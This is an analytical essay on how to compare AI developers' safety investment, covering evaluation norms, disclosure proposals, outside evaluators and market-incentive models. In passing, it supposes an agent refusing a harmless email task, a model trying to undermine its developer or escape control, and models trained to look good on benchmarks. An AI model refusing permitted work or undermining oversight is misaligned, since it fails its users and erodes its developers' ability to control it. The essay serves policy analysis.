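This argument is a reconstruction, since no work that supports part of it sets out the whole. The need for similar tests has the best support. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defends it in detail for red-teaming, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that safety evaluations in biology vary widely in purpose and method. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warns that capability evaluations aren't on track for the role people expect of them, which suggests that people do rely on them. Research on competition partly supports the claim that developers won't converge on their own, though it mostly concerns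 how safely companies act, not how they report tests. The claim that comparing investment means comparing risk removed is an assumption about why people care about spending.

Evaluation norms cover which tests developers should run and how, while disclosure norms cover what developers should publish about whatever tests they ran. Developers could agree on what to publish and still run different tests.

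### The same money, two different tests

Suppose Marlow's developer spends $10 million on preventing payments to fraudsters, and failures on its own test fall from 4% to 2%. A rival spends the same amount on its email assistant, and failures on a different test fall from 10% to 4%.

Readers can conclude that each product probably got better at its own company's test if the company ran the same test before and after and didn't train the product on the questions. They would also need to know the size of the tests. With 200 emails, Marlow's drop from eight failures to four could easily be chance, but the rival's drop from 20 to eight probably wasn't.

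Readers can't conclude that either company spent its money better. The rival removed more percentage points (six, against two) and a larger share of its failures (60%, against 50%), but Marlow ended with the lower failure rate. Even on a shared test, a reader would have to decide which of these matters most. On different tests, the two products could be equally safe, both before and after:

| | Before | After |
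|---|---|---|
| Either product's failures on ordinary fake invoices | 1% | 1% |
| Either product's failures on invoices from skilled fraudsters | 13% | 5% |
| Marlow's test, with a quarter of invoices from skilled fraudsters | 4% | 2% |
| The rival's test, with three quarters from skilled fraudsters | 10% | 4% |

Here both companies bought exactly the same improvement, and the whole difference in their results comes from the mix of invoices.

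Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for comparing the success rates of attacks on AI systems. The quantities must be worth comparing, which depends on what counts as a success, which attacks the test represents and what the attacker can do. Each test must also measure its quantity accurately. They liken violating the first condition to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one. More patients wouldn't make that comparison fair, just as more invoices wouldn't make safety investment figures comparable if they count different things as safety.

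Even with a shared test, if Marlow's developer switched to a better model during the safety work, failures might have fallen without that work. To find out what the $10 million achieved, the company would have to test the new model with and without the safety work.

### Comparing budgets under common accounting rules

One objection is that investment is an input, so people can compare it without measuring risk. A regulator could define safety spending, require every company to use that definition and have auditors check the figures.

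Some investors want companies to disclose comparable information about AI generally. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) describes a draft in which a committee that advises the US securities regulator found "a lack of consistency" in companies' AI disclosures, which makes it hard for investors to compare companies. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, also want more comparable disclosures under securities law. Under their proposal, whether a company must report would depend on how AI affects its operations, customers or finances, not on technical thresholds.

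Common accounts would show whether Marlow's developer devotes more resources to safety than its rival. Readers don't need a shared fraud test to worry about a company that spends almost nothing. But the accounts wouldn't show whose $10 million did more for safety, and accounting rules are themselves a shared norm. The objection shows that people can compare spending without common tests, but they still need common definitions of safety spending. To follow one company over time, they need only that company to keep its own definition consistent.

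### Learning from incidents and experts

Safety incidents are also evidence about risk, and they prove that a failure can happen when an evaluation may only suggest it. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six new incidents and said it was introducing a process for reporting such problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

Incident counts are a poor basis for comparing companies, however. A company that looks harder will find more incidents, so OpenAI's count could rise because its new process works. A fair comparison would need a common definition of an incident and usage figures for each system. Incident data would also arrive too late to help prevent a kind of disaster that has never happened before.

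Experts can judge risks that nobody knows how to test. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. But these experts judged which risks deserve priority, not which company had reduced them most. Experts who grade companies, as in the AI Safety Index, depend heavily on what the companies disclose.

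One participant in the Delphi study suggested that developers form a mutual insurer, a company owned by its policyholders, which would police its members and set minimum standards. The insurer would have to decide whether Marlow's developer should pay a higher premium than its rival, so it would have a financial reason to demand comparable evidence.

### One evaluator for every system

Developers wouldn't have to agree on a test if an outsider ran the same one on all their products. If one evaluator gave Marlow and its rival the same invoices, differences in the mix could no longer distort the comparison. The US government has some of what it would need to run such a test. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft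 and xAI before release.

This is a good reply to the claim that developers themselves must converge. It doesn't guarantee accurate measurement, because a grader can be better at spotting one product's failures than another's. Suppose both products fail 5% of the time, but the grader catches 90% of Marlow's failures and only 60% of the rival's. Marlow's measured failure rate would be 4.5% and the rival's would be 3%. The evaluator would need to check a sample of the grades for each product. To judge investment, it would also need to test the versions from before the safety work.

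The evaluator would also have to keep the details of its method constant, as an early trial showed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, the same benchmark of school maths problems. Singapore first measured a score of 89.9%, while the UK measured 94.8% and the US 96.4%. After the teams shared their code and logs, they traced the differences to how their software extracted answers and how long it let the model's reasoning run. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

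On a reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 out of 100. The American team, which asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its prompts, had the highest score. The gap came from the institutes' different choices about how much effort to put in, rather than from a fixable error. A single evaluator would have to make the same choice for every system.

### Whether market pressure would be enough

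Companies might also converge without a formal agreement if customers punished unsafe products. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), published in October, is a mathematical model of how far profit alone would encourage safety investment. In it, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. Events happen in this order:

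1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. It negotiates a fee with each firm.
3. Each firm decides how much extra safety training to do for its own product.
4. The firms compete for customers.

If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the travel agency bears the cost. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / N^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost from accidents when training is minimal, and β describes how quickly more data reduces accidents. N is the effective amount of safety data:

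N = k + n^ρ

Here k is the firm's own data and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful for a particular firm's task.

Each firm has a target for N and makes up any shortfall in the provider's work. If the target is 100 and the provider's work is worth 60, the firm adds 40. If the provider's work is worth 80, the firm adds only 20 and the product is no safer. This matters when comparing investment, because a provider can spend more without making the final product safer. The total rises only when the provider's contribution exceeds the firms' target.

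The target depends on the price of data, how much a firm's costs affect its profits, and the cost of accidents, b. It is proportional to b^(1/(1+β)), so if β is 1, doubling b raises the target by about 41%.

Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants an advantage over the others. Stronger competition can still lower total investment by reducing the firms' profits. The provider may invest too little because it keeps only part of the gain from its work. Suppose it charges a subscription, keeps half of the gain, and ρ is ½. It will then collect only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise industry profit, as long as the firms do some training of their own. The firms as a group would be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates alone.

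In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces total investment, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. In Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's model (*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, 2025), a weak standard that covers only the firms adapting the AI can backfire, but a stronger one that also covers the provider can benefit everyone by holding each side to its contribution. Tsoy attributes the difference to their model, which treats costs more simply and leaves out competition between firms and bargaining over fees. It is hard to know which model is closer to reality.

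Neither result shows that markets would make tests comparable. The firms in Tsoy's model know how much safer the extra data makes their product, but real buyers have to find out, which is the original problem. The model also has only one provider, so it can't show whether competing developers would adopt the same tests. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, which could harm many people who never bought the product.

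Large customers could still set a shared norm for developers. If every bank demanded the same fraud test before buying an email assistant, Marlow's developer and its rival would both have to run it.

Competition can also discourage safety and openness. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe choices let them move faster. They responded to their opponent's previous choice and were more likely to choose the unsafe option when behind. This is weak evidence about real companies, which face lawyers, regulators and much larger stakes. A developer might also withhold a safety warning because publishing it could help competitors move faster, the risk named in the title of *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026).

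The largest developers seem to doubt that they will converge without an agreement. In September OpenAI said it was working with others on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight.

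### Opening up the evidence first

A standard for evaluations may not be the right place to start, even if comparison eventually needs shared norms. Cotra thinks it will probably take shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally, to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. But people can't yet discuss those standards sensibly, because they don't share an understanding of how large the risk is now, what each company does about it or how well those efforts work.

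This is why Cotra would put publishing evidence ahead of verifying compliance. Rival companies find it socially and legally difficult to exchange details in private. Their researchers read each other's system cards and risk reports to learn how to handle practical problems, but those documents usually lack enough detail to copy from. Publication would also let outside scientists help write the standards. These scientists could be harmed by a catastrophe but have less to gain than employees from moving fast, so they might balance safety and speed differently.

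The trial by the three government institutes fits this argument. They found out why their maths scores differed by sharing their logs, not by following an agreed standard. Disclosure would also have helped readers compare the two email assistants. If both companies had published separate results for ordinary and skilled fraud, readers could have seen that the improvements were identical despite the different tests. They would only have needed some assurance that both companies meant the same thing by "skilled".

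Cotra's proposal still depends on companies publishing evidence that they now keep private, and most have little commercial reason to do so. It probably needs a disclosure norm from the start, even if an evaluation norm can wait. The case for delaying an evaluation norm is also much stronger for loss of control than for wrong payments. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine its developer. Testers can easily tell when Marlow has paid a fraudster, though, and could agree on a basic test now.

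### The danger of fixing a test too early

A law that requires a particular test can remain in force after the test has stopped being useful. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations with "standardised protocols" but offers little guidance on what they should contain. The paper says there is good reason for this, because evaluation methods change quickly and detailed rules would soon be obsolete. The institutes in the 2024 trial already thought their maths benchmark was probably too easy for the best models. If a law passed that year had required every developer to report a score on it, the scores would have been comparable but almost uninformative.

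In *A Moving Target*, Leicht also uses the AI Act as a warning, arguing that precaution and a wish to lead the world in regulation are a poor basis for regulating a new technology. Leicht doesn't favour a long ban on regulation either, because governments might need to act on AI at any moment.

Methods for testing agents are especially unsettled. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of the government evaluators' network tested agents in nine languages for fraud and leaks of private information. So few suitable public tests existed that the team had to adapt some tasks written for chatbots. The team was more interested in finding problems with the method than in the models' results.

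Seah and colleagues scored agents differently from the later test by Singapore and South Korea, although both countries took part in both exercises. Suppose an AI agent refuses a harmless request to email a meeting summary. Seah and colleagues would count the refusal as a failure. In the later test, the agent would lose marks for not doing the task, but its safety score would exclude any criteria it never reached. Requiring either method now would unintentionally determine whether an agent can appear safe by doing nothing.

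Developers can also train for a fixed test. Suppose the law requires every email assistant to take the same 500-invoice test. Marlow's developer trains it on very similar invoices, and its failure rate on the test falls from 4% to 1%, but real customers lose as much money as before. The rival spends its budget on new kinds of fraud that the test doesn't cover, and its score barely changes. The shared test would then make the less useful investment look better. Cotra has a similar worry that outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to do well on existing alignment benchmarks.

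*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends keeping test materials secure and maintaining them over time, so that developers can't game them as easily. A trusted evaluator could keep the invoices secret and replace them regularly. Outsiders could not then rerun the test, and results from different years would be harder to compare, but these drawbacks seem smaller than those of a test that every developer has practised.

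### Common rules or local experiments

OpenAI supports harmonisation, meaning similar rules across jurisdictions. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes complementary national and international standards, with common measurements and ways of reporting incidents. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* suggests adopting safeguards that already have consensus and strengthening them with experience. Developers could then use the same evidence in several countries, and readers could compare it.

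A company with a large market share also benefits if the common standard resembles what it already does. Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI companies describe their own evaluations in the language of standards, which makes the measurements look neutral and gives the companies more power over policy. This is a fair concern about a standards body run by three developers. If their test missed an important kind of fraud, harmonisation would spread the mistake to every country that adopted the test.

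Letting jurisdictions experiment limits that damage. If one state required developers to publish their tests and another required audits, both could learn which approach worked better, but only if they counted the same failures. If one counted wrong payments and the other counted customer complaints, the experiment would have the same flaw as the two email assistants' tests.

Comparing the laws themselves isn't a substitute, because a score for a law's text can't show whether anyone became safer. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades countries' safety standards partly on how specific they are, and gives its highest level to comprehensive standards with detailed technical requirements. A law that required an obsolete benchmark in great detail could score well on that criterion. The framework partly addresses this by also assessing whether standards are adaptable.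 As a modest compromise, governments could agree on a few outcomes to count and otherwise write their own rules.

### What each proposed norm would let readers compare

Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a July draft, comes closest to recommending that companies disclose their safety investment. It applies to companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, and covers governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. Under risk management, it suggests that companies disclose the "people, budget, and time" they devote to assessing, managing and disclosing AI's impacts, risks and opportunities.

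The draft doesn't define which staff or costs to include, so two companies could still report truthful totals that aren't comparable. Because the total covers opportunities as well as risks, it could include people looking for profitable new uses of AI. Companies can also leave out information that isn't material, meaning that it couldn't reasonably influence the decisions of a report's main readers. Marlow's developer could omit its $10 million if it judged that investors wouldn't care.

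These limits partly reflect the draft's purpose. Partnership on AI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* argues that companies need guidance on existing reporting standards, not a new standard. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, recommend consistent methods from year to year, and standard topics and formats so that readers can compare companies. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, and Allison-Hope consults for it. They doubt that benchmark scores mean much to investors or policymakers. The draft lists system cards, not financial filings, among the documents safety researchers mainly use.

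Other proposals concentrate on evidence about risk. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* recommends that companies publish risk reports and that outsiders without conflicts of interest comment on whether the redactions are reasonable and whether they hide key evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain kinds of advanced training. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" for now.

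*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that a leading research conference enforce a minimum norm, though a conference has little influence over system cards that companies don't submit to it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that companies agree on a list of warning signs, meaning capabilities that tend to come before dangerous ones, and commit in advance to protections for each. The companies would start through the Frontier Model Forum, and international standards bodies would then refine the list.

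| Proposed norm | What readers could compare | What they still couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI's disclosures | How companies oversee AI and, with common definitions, what they spend | How much risk the spending removed |
| Redwood Research's risk reports | How well the evidence supports each company's conclusion | Whose system is safer, if the tests differ |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Which dangers and safeguards each argument covers | How likely each argument is to be wrong |
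| Reproducibility rules | Which results hold up when others repeat the test | Whether different tests measure the same thing |
| Shared warning signs | Whether companies add protections at the same point | How well the protections work |
| Common measurements and incident reports | Test results and, with usage figures, incident rates | What caused any improvement |

Readers would need more than any single norm in the table to judge whether Marlow's developer or its rival spent $10 million better. They would need a common definition of the spending, results for the same kinds of fraud, and a test of each product with and without the safety work. Only getting results for the same kinds of fraud requires the two companies to coordinate their testing, and an outside evaluator could do that for them.
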